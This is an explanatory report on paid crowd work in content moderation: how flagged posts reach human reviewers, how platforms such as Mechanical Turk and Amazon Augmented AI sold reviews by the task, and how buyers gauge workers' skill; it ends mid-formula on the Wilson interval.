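# Ghost work in content moderation: hiring crowd workers on demand for small batches of tasks

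## What ghost work is and where it enters content moderation

Ghost work is paid human work that is bought task by task and hidden behind software. The name comes from *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019), a book by an anthropologist and a computer scientist that draws on five years of research among online workers in the United States and India. One of its main examples is content moderation, which means deciding whether a user's post may stay on a service under that service's rules and the law. On a dating app, a filter often catches obscene pictures, but users may not know that some pictures go to a person in another city, who looks at each for a few seconds, clicks a button and earns a small payment.

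### The path of a flagged post

Posts commonly enter moderation in two ways. Users report them, as when a member of a dating site reports another member's photograph as obscene, and automatic filters scan uploads whether or not anyone complains. *Behind the Screen* (Roberts, 2014), an early academic study of content moderation, adds complaints from outside companies, for instance about material they own, and notes that some sites check posts before publishing them.

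A reported photograph does not necessarily go to a person. On most large services, a classifier, a program trained on examples that people have already labelled, first scores the photograph for how likely it is to break a rule. The operator sets thresholds that determine what happens next. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses an arrangement with two thresholds. If the score is above the upper threshold, the software removes the photograph. If it is below the lower one, the photograph stays up. Anything in between goes to a human reviewer, so with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, a photograph that scores 0.6 waits for a person. Moving the thresholds apart improves accuracy but requires more human review, and in the paper's simulations the gains in accuracy taper off as review increases. The cheaper human judgements are,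 the further apart a company can afford to set the thresholds.

The social network Bluesky runs images through a commercial classifier from the company Hive, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 36 posts that the classifier had missed. Twenty-two of them had scored between 0.55 and the cut-off for a label, so sending posts in that range to human reviewers would have caught them. It would not catch posts on which the model is confident but people disagree, and *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be more confident where people disagree more. Satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language may therefore miss human review, although these are the posts where a person's reading is most useful.

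If the photograph does reach a person, it joins a queue. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer at Facebook's parent company works through an assigned queue of posts. Nudity may need only a quick look, while a possible case of bullying goes to someone with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass it up to policy specialists. Software moves the most critical material to the front of the queue, according to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020). The reviewer then leaves the post up, restricts it or takes it down.

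The member who uploaded the photograph may appeal. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish the number of complaints made through their internal systems and the number of disputes that went to out-of-court settlement bodies, as *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains. An internal appeal is a limited check. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that the second review uses the same policy, training and tools as the first. A reversal is still useful as the platform's admission that it erred under its own rules, but no outsider has reviewed the case.

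### Live decisions and training labels

People do paid work at two points along this path. Some decide live cases, in the review queue or on appeal. Others label examples used to train or test the classifier, perhaps long before our photograph exists.

Gray and Suri met workers who judged whether material was acceptable and workers who labelled training data. Joan, in Houston, made some of her best money judging pictures that users of Twitter, Match.com and similar services had flagged as offensive. Kala, in Bangalore, checked phrases for adult content and asked her two teenage sons for help when she did not know the slang. Justin, a stay-at-home father, labelled images as training data and had to look up what a "camelback couch" was before he could tag one. That task had nothing to do with moderation, but a classifier for hate speech needs the same kind of worker to label harder material.

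Joan found her tasks on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that Amazon ran until September 2026, and its vocabulary is now in general use. A *microtask* is a unit of paid work that lasts seconds or minutes, such as judging one image. A *requester* is the company or person that posts and pays for microtasks, usually in a *batch*, a set of one kind posted together. A *crowd platform* is the service that connects requesters with registered workers. Requesters can hire through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program uses to call on another. A few lines of code post the image, collect the answer and pay the worker. To the requester, this looks much like calling any other software, which is a large part of why the worker goes unseen.

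A labelling mistake can affect many more posts than a mistake in live moderation. If Joan misjudges a photograph, one member loses one photograph and may be able to appeal. If a labeller marks a reclaimed slur as hate speech, the error goes into a classifier that will score a great many posts, and the people who wrote them can't contest the label. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) describes how moderators' live decisions also become part of datasets that companies use to train automatic detection, so a moderator may produce training labels all day without having taken a labelling job.

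Even when an algorithm removes material unaided, people supplied the data and settings behind it, as *Occupational safety and health risks of online content review work*, from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), points out. Human work is, however, shifting towards testing the software. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* describes moderation in which automated systems decide nearly every eligible item unless the law requires a human. People still judge posts, but they do so to check a sample of the automated decisions and estimate how many are right.

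### What makes the work ghostly

Gray and Suri's book opens with labour that is hard to see and "often intentionally hidden". Their companion text, *Ghost Work Reader's Guide*, applies the term more exactly to labour conditions that "fail to see or intentionally devalue" what people contribute. In this sense, a job can become ghost work because of how the worker is treated. In on-demand hiring, a buyer engages someone for a single task or batch, with no commitment before or after it. Gray and Suri consider this neither good nor bad in itself, but think it easily becomes ghost work when nobody acknowledges the worker.

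Gray and Suri cite two organizations that bring in workers through software as evidence that such work "need not be ghostly". LeadGenius, a start-up, built its task-based service around a minimum wage, set hours and mentoring. Amara, a non-profit that captions and translates video, lets people choose between paid and voluntary work and encourages them to collaborate.

Another common definition is looser and counts as ghost work any work that a person does and a customer believes a machine did. This definition and Gray and Suri's often cover the same jobs, but they can differ for a company like Meta, which says openly that it relies on thousands of human reviewers. Under the looser definition, the reviewers' work is no longer ghost work for a user who knows this. It may well still be ghost work under Gray and Suri's definition, since knowing that reviewers exist does little for their standing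 or pay. The rest of this report uses Gray and Suri's definition because it is more useful for a question about labour.

The related terms *microwork*, *gig work* and *outsourcing* are easy to confuse because one worker can fit all three. *Microwork* refers to the size of the task. *Gig work* refers to being hired job by job, and much of it is visible to customers, such as courier delivery. *Outsourcing* refers to who employs the worker, and an outsourced job can be full-time. Kala, for example, did microtasks for up to about fifteen hours a week, when she could find them, on a platform that Microsoft had built for its own use, which she reached through an outsourcing company.

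### Four kinds of worksite

Roberts classified paid moderation by where it happens and on what terms. The classification is still in use, including in a study by EU-OSHA.

| Worksite | Who moderates, and where | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | People on the premises of the company whose service they moderate | Anything from a permanent post to a fixed-term contract through a third party |
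| Boutique firm | Specialists in brand management or moderation, often serving clients outside the technology industry | From permanent jobs to contracts for a single job |
| Call centre | Staff of a large outsourcing company that sells moderation among other services | Employment by the outsourcing company, often at low hourly pay |
| Microlabour website | Scattered individuals working online | Payment per item, with no salary or benefits |

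On-demand crowd work belongs in the last row. Roberts found moderation tasks on Mechanical Turk in 2011 that paid one cent per image. The categories overlap, however. A boutique firm may take on contractors for one job, "in-house" may describe someone paid by an agency, and Kala worked between an outsourcing company and a microtask platform. Companies also combine the types. Roberts describes some whose contract staff at headquarters share cases with call centres in Manila or Gurgaon, and others that send the overflow to microlabour sites piece by piece.

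Crowd workers are the smaller part of this workforce. Employees of outsourcing companies, usually called vendors, do most full-time moderation. Meta's *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019) stated that most of the company's reviewers worked full time for its partners, and in January 2022 Meta said those partners had more than 15,000 reviewers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) counts tens of thousands of moderators worldwide, some employed by technology companies and many more by outsourcing firms. Nobody has a comparable figure for crowd workers. EU-OSHA notes that the review workforce of 10,000 YouTube planned for 2018 did not include anyone the company engaged through digital labour platforms.

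The vendor figures are quickly becoming outdated. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors as AI took over more enforcement, keeping people for the most serious decisions, such as appeals against the disabling of an account. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the firms that had supplied its moderators. By June, Hutchinson (2026) was reporting in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, citing Axios, that AI already did half of the company's content review. These cuts to vendor staff do not imply that crowd work is growing.

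Pidoux and colleagues also distinguish the two workforces by how they are managed. Outsourcing companies have human managers, while crowd platforms use algorithms to manage workers. A call-centre moderator can take a grievance to a supervisor, but a crowd worker has only a website account and no supervisor to approach.

### Three hard cases

A moderator who works regular shifts for a vendor, under a contract and an agreement not to discuss the job, still does ghost work on the definition above, even though she isn't hired on demand. She judges posts one at a time, often against a quota, for users who will never know she was involved, and she may not tell them. The secrecy agreement alone doesn't make her job ghost work, since many well-regarded professionals sign one too, and EU-OSHA notes that such agreements also shield moderators from online abuse. The deciding factor is that the secrecy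 is combined with low pay and low standing. A stricter reader could object that the definition shouldn't include her, because Gray and Suri studied platforms that hand out individual tasks. Pidoux and colleagues, several of whom moderated Facebook or TikTok for vendors and now help run the African Content Moderators Union, raise a different objection. They argue that describing such workers as "invisible" can itself undermine their fight for recognition.

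Volunteers who moderate online communities do neither ghost work nor on-demand work, because no one hires or pays them and the members generally know who they are. Companies can still undervalue them, and the line between a volunteer and an unpaid worker is open to dispute. Tens of thousands of volunteers ran AOL's chatrooms in the 1990s, and their protests led to a class action that ended in a $15 million settlement in 2011. Still, applying "ghost work" to everyone whose efforts go unthanked would make the term too broad to be very useful.

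A freelancer who labels a batch of posts as hateful or harmless for a training set is doing on-demand work. She isn't moderating a live platform, because her labels don't remove any posts. Under the usual terms of a crowd platform, her work is also ghost work, but not because the job is short. If the requester credited her in the dataset's documentation, paid her for the time she spends reading the guidelines, and answered her questions about what counts as hateful, it would be hard to call it ghost work, even though she would be just as free to leave when the batch ran out and just as unsure of getting another.

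## How platforms buy moderation in small batches

Amazon Augmented AI, a service from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sends a machine-learning model's doubtful outputs to people for checking. It includes a ready-made workflow for image moderation. AWS documented the settings in detail, which makes it unusually easy to see how a company buys moderation by the piece. Customers could have Mechanical Turk workers do the checking until that marketplace closed on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Existing customers can still use the service with their own staff or a vendor's.

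### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a member of a dating site reports a photograph as obscene. The site sends it to Amazon Rekognition, a classifier that returns labels such as "Suggestive", each with a percentage confidence. A rule that the site has already written determines whether a person also reviews it. AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI* explains that the rule can name a label and a range of confidence. A customer would use this to set up the middle band between two thresholds that Muric and Minton analyse. The rule can also select a set percentage of images at random, which catches some of the classifier's high-confidence mistakes. The sample rule requires human review when Rekognition's confidence is above 95% that a picture shows women's swimwear or underwear but below 98% that it is suggestive.

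If the photograph meets the rule, the software posts a task on terms that the site fixed beforehand. AWS's *HumanLoopConfig* lists the choices:

| Setting | What the buyer could choose |
|---|---|
| Workers per image | One, two or three |
| Pay per worker for each image | One of 16 amounts, from $0.012 to $1.20 |
| Time to finish, once a worker has accepted | 30 seconds or more, with one hour as the default |
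| Time the task stays on offer | One second or more |
| Title and description | Up to 128 and 255 characters |
| Keywords that help workers find the task | Up to five |

According to AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*, the site also had to declare that the photograph contained no personal information, or the task would fail. It could also declare that the photograph contained no adult content. If it didn't, AWS might restrict which workers could see the photograph. Neither declaration suits moderation well, because a dating photograph usually shows somebody's face, and a site that already knew whether the picture was adult would have no reason to ask workers. AWS's sample code for reviewing possibly indecent images includes both declarations anyway.

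The task then appeared on Mechanical Turk among everyone else's. According to AWS's *HIT attributes*, the marketplace grouped tasks with the same title, description, pay, time limit and entry requirements, so a worker who finished one could go straight to the next. A buyer could therefore send images one at a time, as they came in, and workers would still see something like a batch. If a worker accepted a task and let the time run out, the marketplace offered it to someone else. If nobody took it before the offer expired, the site had to decide about the photograph without an answer.

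The buyer got back a short record. AWS's *Amazon A2I Output Data* gives an example in which Rekognition was 96.7% confident that an image was suggestive, just under the 98% limit. The record includes the reason for the review, the worker's answer, the submission time and a code for the worker. It can also show how many seconds the worker spent. For image moderation, it keeps only positive answers, so a worker who saw nothing wrong leaves no label. When three workers reviewed the same image, Augmented AI returned all three answers, and the buyer had to settle any disagreement.

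A buyer who posted directly on Mechanical Turk also had to approve or reject the work, and the worker was paid only on approval. If the buyer did nothing, the marketplace approved the answer automatically after a delay the buyer had chosen. AWS urged buyers to keep that delay short because workers were waiting for their money. When the marketplace closed, buyers had until 30 October 2026 to approve or reject the last answers, and Mechanical Turk approved any that remained.

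Platforms paid AWS a fee for each image that people reviewed, plus the workers' pay. The fee was three cents for each of the first 100,000 images in a month and two cents for each one after that. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI* gives the example of a social media company whose own employees check 150,000 images a month, for a fee of $4,000, excluding their wages. Using three Mechanical Turk workers per image instead, at the lowest rate, would have added $5,400 to the fee. A batch of 1,000 images reviewed the same way would have cost $66, with $30 going to AWS and $36 to the workers.

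### Why demand comes in bursts

People's interests change by the hour, and the need for human judgement changes with them. *Improving Twitter Search with Real-Time Human Computation* (Chen and Jain, 2013) describes a system at Twitter that detected sudden surges in searches. A phrase such as "Big Bird" might get almost no searches for months and then surge one evening in October. Twitter had a few hours to find out what people meant by it before they lost interest. Earlier judgements also went out of date. Searches for "Clint Eastwood" were usually about films, but during the Republican convention they may have been about politics, so Twitter had people judge popular phrases again. A moderation queue is subject to similar changes when a violent event fills it with footage or a harmless phrase becomes a coded insult.

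Platforms also need short bursts of judgements for trials. A policy team considering a stricter swimwear rule may want a couple of thousand judgements this week, to see where people disagree about the wording, and none next month. Gray and Suri found that companies use on-demand workers for projects "too speculative or loosely understood" to justify hiring anyone, even through a temp agency. At Twitter, engineers could request thousands of judgements before lunch and have them when they came back, then change the experiment and run it again.

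Some bursts of demand come from gaps in moderators' schedules. In 2012, some customers of the crowd platform CrowdFlower used its photo-moderation service only at night, after their own moderators had gone home, according to a promotional article by SF New Tech.

The best measurements of this unevenness come from Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics*. They obtained records from 2012 to 2016 from a commercial marketplace that they agreed not to name. It drew workers from several sources, including Mechanical Turk. The marketplace handled about 58,000 batches in that time, and the researchers had full data on roughly 12,000 of them, which contained 27 million microtasks done by more than 70,000 workers. A microtask here is one page of work and may hold several questions, such as ten images to flag. The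 data included workers' answers and timings but not their pay, the company that posted each task or the correct answers.

From January 2015, by which time the marketplace was busy, buyers posted a median of about 30,000 microtasks a day, but the daily count ranged from about a dozen to more than 900,000. Buyers posted up to twice as much work on weekdays as on weekend days. The number of batches and the number of different kinds of task also fluctuated, so the swings did not come only from a few customers sending larger batches.

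The number of active workers, however, hardly changed. Jain and colleagues split each week's workers into the busiest tenth and everyone else, and found that the busiest tenth handled most of the changes in workload by spending more time on the platform when there was more to do. Workers also picked up tasks faster in busy periods. On most days the marketplace was short of work, and the researchers point out that people whose whole income comes from crowdsourcing may not find enough suitable tasks in some weeks.

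Many purchases were small. Jain and colleagues grouped batches that asked for the same thing and found many one-off jobs, which a buyer posted in fewer than ten batches and never repeated. The median job had 400 microtasks in total, and 204 jobs had fewer than ten. Most of the work came from larger jobs, though. Three had more than a million microtasks each, so together they supplied at least a ninth of the 27 million. Such large jobs typically grew quickly, ran steadily for a while and then stopped for good. One lasted a month and another most of a year.

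Mechanical Turk showed much the same pattern. In *Scheduling Human Intelligence Tasks in Multi-Tenant Crowd-Powered Systems*, Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux (2016) examined public listings of one-cent tasks from three months in early 2014. Most batches held ten tasks or fewer, but batches of more than 1,000 accounted for most of the tasks that workers completed per minute.

The same study found that workers finished most of a large batch quickly, then slowed down sharply over the last few tasks. Difallah and colleagues suspect that workers prefer big batches because they can learn a task once and keep going, while a few leftover tasks aren't worth searching for. A company that posts twenty images may therefore wait longer for each answer than one that posts twenty thousand. The smaller buyer can pay more or post the task again, but the platform doesn't guarantee a completion time.

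Neither study shows how much of this work was moderation. Jain and colleagues count moderation under "quality assurance", together with spam detection and data cleaning, and give no separate figure for it. They report that by January 2016 the marketplace had seen about 80 distinct jobs with what they call simple goals, a group that includes quality assurance, and about 620 with complex goals. Moderation was therefore probably a small share of the distinct jobs, but one large moderation contract could still have produced a great many tasks. Applying the marketplace's swings to moderation assumes that moderation rose and fell roughly as other work did.

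### The argument from fixed costs

The economic case for buying moderation by the task starts with the fixed costs of hiring. A company has to find a moderator, teach her the rules and set up her tools, no matter how few images it needs reviewed. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Augmented AI (A2I) for human reviews of machine learning predictions* (2020), which promotes an AWS product, says that building a review system means writing custom software and often managing a large workforce, whereas Mechanical Turk offered more than 500,000 contractors already doing machine-learning tasks.

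The next premise is that a company cannot recover those costs on a small batch. Suppose that recruiting and training one moderator costs $2,000, and that she then reviews images for two cents each in wages. Having three crowd workers review each image at 1.2 cents apiece costs 3.6 cents. The employee saves the company 1.6 cents per image, so it recovers the $2,000 after 125,000 images. These figures are invented, apart from the crowd rate, but any plausible ones give the same pattern. For a batch of 1,000 images, the company would spend $2,020 on the employee and $36 on the crowd. For the 150,000 images a month in AWS's example, the employee would be cheaper before the end of the first month.

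The company also has to lack other work to keep the moderator busy and be unable to predict when it will need her again. In that case, it should pay only for the judgements it needs.

Waiting time strengthens the argument, and here it is possible to be exact. Bernstein, Karger and colleagues (2012), in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, calculated what a buyer pays to keep crowd workers on call. In their model the buyer gives *c* workers a small fee to stand by. When a task arrives, one of them leaves the pool to do it and the buyer recruits a replacement. Let ρ be the rate at which tasks arrive divided by the rate at which an empty place fills. The probability that a task arrives to find nobody waiting is

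π(c) = (ρ^c / c!) / (1 + ρ + ρ²/2! + … + ρ^c/c!)

and the average number of people whom the buyer is paying to wait is c − ρ(1 − π(c)). If ρ is 0.5 and the buyer wants fewer than one task in twenty to be delayed, three workers must be on call, and about two and a half of them will be idle at any moment. Bernstein and colleagues show that buyers do better to share a pool. Ten buyers of this kind with separate pools need thirty workers between them. If they combine, ρ becomes 5, and the formula gives a pool of nine.

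A crowd platform works like a very large shared pool of workers who earn nothing while they wait, which is most of its appeal to a buyer with occasional needs. The arithmetic holds only if any worker can do any buyer's task and the buyers' busy moments don't coincide. The first condition is doubtful where each site has its own rules about nudity, and the second often fails. Jain and colleagues found that demand still varied thirtyfold on a marketplace that had already pooled thousands of jobs.

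On a crowd platform, the worker bears the cost of idle time. Kala, the Bangalore worker whom Gray and Suri interviewed, checked her platform almost every day for tasks she could do. A moderator on a vendor's shift would have been paid for that time. The per-task price doesn't cover searching for tasks, and it usually doesn't cover reading instructions either, so part of the buyer's saving comes from workers' unpaid time rather than greater efficiency.

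Buying in small batches may also make moderation less accurate. Chen and Jain tried the standard ways of filtering crowd workers and found that careless or dishonest ones kept getting through. They mention mixing in questions with known answers or working out statistically who is reliable. Both remedies take time and money to prepare. These are also fixed costs, and a buyer with 300 images has as little reason to pay them as to pay for a training course. Task design has a similar problem, according to Jain and colleagues, because a buyer who posts a task only once can't improve the wording after seeing how workers misread it. A small buyer can avoid the expense of hiring, but must then either pay for quality control or do without it.

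Twitter paid by the task but sent its work to a small pool of judges it had picked from the crowd, and for many of them this was a full-time job. They had mailing lists and chatrooms where they could ask what a question meant. Twitter came to trust them enough to act on one person's answer, which saved money and time. This counts against the simple form of the fixed-cost argument. Twitter could not predict each burst of work, but the bursts kept coming, and a company in that position can recover the cost of choosing and training people. A vendor can too, by spreading the cost of training its moderators over several clients. The argument still rules out hiring someone for a single batch, but that is not enough to justify buying the work from strangers.

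The argument from fixed costs is weakest for the largest jobs. If a microtask takes thirty seconds, a million of them take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. That is enough to justify some training, yet buyers bought these jobs by the task too. They may not have known how long a job would run, since even the big ones ended abruptly. But Gray and Suri offer another explanation. They argue that companies have used contingent workers for half a century to avoid negotiating with full-time staff and to stay clear of employment law. Fixed costs are a good reason to buy 1,000 judgements from a crowd, but avoiding an employer's obligations is probably the larger part of the appeal when a company buys a million.

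### Which companies bought judgements this way

The public record of named buyers is short, and in much of it the workers did not decide what happened to anyone's post.

Joan's work judging flagged pictures on Mechanical Turk, which she began in about 2013, comes closest to live moderation by microtask. Her answer may have been one of several on the same picture. CrowdFlower's photo service also handled live material in 2012. A customer's software sent an image's address and received a verdict, on average in under fifteen minutes, for 0.8 to two cents. Several workers contributed to each verdict. Some sites ran every upload through the service, while others used it to screen flagged pictures and had their own employees decide on the ones that looked bad. According to a promotional article in SF New Tech, CrowdFlower had moderated close to 50 million photographs since its founding in 2008.

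Facebook's moderators on oDesk also decided live cases, but they were hired online and remotely for shifts, not microtasks. Their work became public in February 2012, when the website Gawker published a leaked manual, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) identifies as Facebook's "Operations Manual for Live Content Moderators". Under the manual, Big Think reported, moderators had to delete images of sexual activity even if hands or clothes hid the naked parts. oDesk was a marketplace for contractors, and Vakharia and Lease (2013), in *Beyond AMT*, chose it for their comparison of crowd platforms partly because it differed from microtask sites. TheBlaze's *To Delete or Not to Delete* (2012) quotes Gawker's interviews with former moderators in Asia, Africa and Central America, who worked "a few four-hour shifts a week" for extra money.

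Facebook later used contractors from Appen, a data-labelling company, for a narrower job. In a trial it announced in December 2019, part-time "community reviewers" looked for evidence about claims that might be false, and professional fact-checkers still decided whether the claims were false.

Workers labelled material for Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Kala checked phrases on Microsoft's Universal Human Relevance System during Gray and Suri's five years of research, which began in 2013. In January 2013, the Twitter engineers Chen and Jain wrote that the company's judges identified what a search was about so that the site could show suitable posts and advertisements. Gray and Suri describe this work as checking whether a trending phrase was a hack, a glitch or real interest, which sounds much more like moderation than the engineers' account does. In 2018, WIRED reported on a Mechanical Turk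 task in which workers answered questions about the content of YouTube videos to help train the company's moderation software.

Uber's driver checks are a borderline case of content moderation, because workers judged who a driver was rather than whether a post broke a content rule. In 2016 Uber began to ask drivers for a selfie, which software compared with the photograph on file. If the two did not match, perhaps because the driver had shaved off his beard, Uber's system suspended the account and sent both pictures to a worker on CrowdFlower, who had to answer before a timer ran out. The answer decided whether the driver could pick up the next passenger, so more was at stake than in deleting most photographs. Uber bought these decisions the same way a dating site would buy moderation judgements.

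Gray and Suri estimate that such checks took place about 13,000 times a day in the United States, or once in every hundred Uber pickups. No comparable daily figure is public for the cases that involve content. AWS's figure of 500,000 counts the contractors available for machine-learning tasks of every kind. Gray and Suri also say that every large technology company runs an internal platform like Microsoft's. Purchases there never appear on a public marketplace, so researchers can't count them. Much of what outsiders know came from a leaked manual, interviews with workers, and companies promoting what they sell.

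The closure of Amazon Mechanical Turk will also make past purchases harder to trace. The platform will keep transaction histories available until 28 January 2027. After that, anyone who wants to know what a company bought there will depend on records that the company or its workers saved.

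## What the buyer knows about a worker's skill

A worker who moderates well knows the service's rules, which may forbid pictures that the law allows. She understands slang and dialect, and knows enough about the place a post comes from to catch an insult that outsiders would miss. She also keeps to the same standard after judging hundreds of pictures. Kala has an engineering degree, but she consulted her sons about slang and told Gray and Suri that the boys were "more qualified to recognize these words than me". Microsoft received her answer as a single click, which didn't show who had known the slang.

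On many platforms, according to Gray and Suri, a requester doesn't know a worker's gender, location, age or previous experience. Suri had hired crowd workers for his own experiments for years and knew little about them. When Gray asked other requesters about the people who did their tasks, the replies ranged from "I don't know" to "Why would I want to know that!?" Anonymity makes it easier for people whom ordinary employers turn away to earn an income, and a worker's age doesn't affect the quality of their verdict on a photograph. But anonymity also hides where a moderator has lived, and her grasp of dialect and local politics depends heavily on that.

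Asking workers about themselves doesn't help much, because a requester can rarely check the answers. *Investigating Crowdsourcing to Generate Distractors for Multiple-Choice Assessments* (2019) needed people who had recently taken a first course in cybersecurity. Mechanical Turk offered a paid filter by income, which didn't help, and the researchers had no way to verify that anyone had taken the course.

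### What 52 requesters went by

In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what requesters do when they don't know how skilled a worker is. Between November 2022 and January 2023, Rothschild and a class of graduate students interviewed people in the United States who had bought data work for AI systems, and asked them to walk through a task they had used. The team kept 52 of the 87 interviews, dropping those that were off topic or of poor quality. Of the 52 requesters, 38 bought work for research and 14 for commercial products, and 46 had used Mechanical Turk. Some of the tasks resembled content moderation, such as rating the violent intent of social media posts.

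Many of the requesters pictured the workers as "the general public". One had "no idea" who they were, and another called them "strangers on the platform". One requester had corresponded with a few workers who lived on disability benefits and imagined the rest were similar, but admitted that these were only the ones who wrote. Requesters thought about who had done the work mainly when the data disappointed them. They spoke of "bad actors" and cheats, but nobody in the 52 interviews described an individual worker as good.

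Requesters relied on proxies, Rothschild and colleagues' word for the filters and small tests that stand in for knowledge of the worker. They set the same proxy very differently. One wanted an approval rate above 95%, another at least 98% and a third 99%. The minimum number of past tasks was 50 for one requester and 1,000 for another. Some had copied their settings from published papers or online forums. Requesters also watched for odd patterns, such as a worker who always chose option B, and a few went by gut feeling.

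Some buyers treat speed as a sign of carelessness, which can penalise the skilled workers they should want. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* that workers who checked statements about images got about 25% faster with practice, from 4.5 seconds each to under 3.4, while their accuracy held steady. A buyer who sets the minimum time by trying the task in the office is basing it on a beginner's speed.

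Rothschild and colleagues conclude that requesters hold naive or unchallenged ideas about workers. They also conclude that the proxies lack reliability, because no two people apply them alike, and validity, because nobody has shown that they measure what they are supposed to. The first conclusion has good evidence, though the students found many of the interviewees through their own networks, and a company that buys moderation every week may know more than a university lab. The interviews support the second conclusion less well, because the team didn't compare the proxies with the quality of anyone's work, which other researchers have done.

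### Records that the platform keeps

The *approval rate* is the percentage of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters accepted. According to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, Mechanical Turk set the rate at 100% for anyone who had submitted fewer than 100 tasks, because Amazon considered the true figure "statistically meaningless" for so few tasks. A newcomer who had ten of her first twenty tasks rejected therefore passed a 99% filter, unless the requester also set a minimum number of approved tasks.

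Even a long approval record mostly shows that nobody objected, since a requester's silence counted as approval. One requester Rothschild interviewed accepted nearly everything short of deliberate sabotage. *Crowd Guilds* (Whiting, Gamage and colleagues, 2016) calls such scores "notoriously inflated and uninformative".

Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, checked the scores against actual work. Kummerfeld sorted American workers into 15 groups of about 15 people by approval rate and number of approved tasks. The workers marked every mention of two particular people or things in a document, then scored how positive or negative short texts were. In the groups with approval rates below 99%, fewer than a quarter of the workers reached an acceptable standard on the first task, and these groups also did worse on the second. *Assessing the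 quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (2025), a study of more than 1,300 workers, similarly found that those with approval rates of 95% or more still missed many simple attention checks. Most of the useful information seems to lie above 99%, where a couple of unfair rejections can shut out a good worker.

The *number of past tasks* measures persistence. Kummerfeld found that requesters were often advised to require at least 5,000, which workers on Reddit typically took a little over two months to reach. Among workers with approval rates of 99% or more, those with longer histories did better at marking mentions. On the sentiment job, however, workers with mid-length histories did worse than both the newest and the most experienced. Each group had only 15 people, so one person moves the result by about seven percentage points and the exact pattern means little,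 but it does suggest that one threshold may not suit every kind of work. Experienced workers were also more likely to open the harder job, look at it and leave, so some of their apparent skill may have come from knowing which tasks to decline.

A *country filter* seems closer to what a moderation buyer needs. Amazon took a worker's location from the mailing address she gave, and a requester could narrow the filter to a single American state. One of Rothschild's interviewees knew that workers could use software to appear to be in another country. Another posted tasks during working hours in the countries they wanted, as a rough check. A worker's actual location sometimes matters a good deal. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) cites an experiment in which workers in the United States did significantly better than workers in India at analysing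 American political blogs, and another in which the two groups judged relevance about equally well. Much moderation resembles the blog task. But country is a crude measure of language, because a filter for the United States lets in people who can't follow a given American dialect and keeps out emigrants who grew up speaking it.

Platforms also awarded badges. According to *Selecting Worker Requirements*, by CloudResearch, a company that recruits research participants, Amazon used statistical models to choose workers for its "Masters" badge, did not publish the criteria, and charged requesters an extra 5% to hire them. The evidence on whether Masters were better is mixed. In the 2025 study they almost never missed an attention question, but Trenge and Griffith's *Master Turkers* found that they gave less reliable answers than other workers on two established questionnaires. Requesters also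 disagreed. One of Rothschild's interviewees had calculated that Masters were cheaper in the end because their results were so much better, while another stopped paying for them after reading on a forum that other filters would find the same people. Both experiments used questionnaires, so they measured attention and consistency but not whether a worker could recognise a slur.

CrowdFlower's "Level 2" badge was better evidence of skill. According to the platform's description in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), workers with the badge had answered more than a hundred questions with known answers, "across a large set of Job types", and had scored very highly. A buyer could not tell from the badge whether any of those jobs had been moderation.

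### Tests that the buyer sets

A *qualification test* comes before the paid work. In Amazon's *Create a qualification requirement that workers have achieved at least 80% accuracy*, the buyer posts tasks whose answers it already knows, records each worker's score and then opens the real batch only to those who scored 80% or more. Unlike the platform's records, such a test can measure whether a worker understands this buyer's rules. Hettiachchi and colleagues advise including the full range of cases and making the test hard enough that nobody passes without understanding the instructions. For a nudity policy, the cases might include paintings, breastfeeding and swimwear as well as obvious pornography. Because the worker knows she is taking a test, her score shows what she can do when she is trying, but not how consistently she will work afterwards.

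*Test questions*, also called gold questions, address that weakness. The requester mixes items with known answers into the real work, where the worker can't tell them apart. *SemStyle* (2018), a project on computer-written image captions, used them on CrowdFlower, which required workers to get at least 70% right. The platform never gave a worker the same test question twice, so the number of test questions limited how much work any one person could do. Workers kept missing a few questions, which the researchers judged to be faulty and revised or removed.

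Reusing a small set of test questions is risky. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers recognise repeated test questions and flag them, and Hettiachchi and colleagues add that workers can identify them collectively and take extra care only on those questions. To prevent this in one experiment, Hata and colleagues prepared 11,290 different test questions.

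Easy test questions are a bigger problem in moderation than in most other work. Hata's questions were deliberately obvious, such as the caption "A very tall sailboat" beside a picture of a woman in a white dress. Questions like that catch people who aren't looking, but they don't show whether a worker can tell a reclaimed slur from an attack. A question that tested this would need a "known" answer, and careful people may disagree on what that answer is. *SemStyle* began with clear examples and added items on which all three of its annotators had agreed. This is fair to workers, but it makes the test easier than the job, so a buyer who reads the score as a worker's accuracy on real posts will tend to overestimate that accuracy.

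### How much a short test can show

Suppose that a worker gets nine out of ten test questions right. Her true accuracy is the share she would get right over a very long run of similar questions, and it may be well above or below 90%. The Wilson interval is a standard way of putting bounds on it. If *p* is the share she got right, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96, for 95% confidence, the bounds are

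(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
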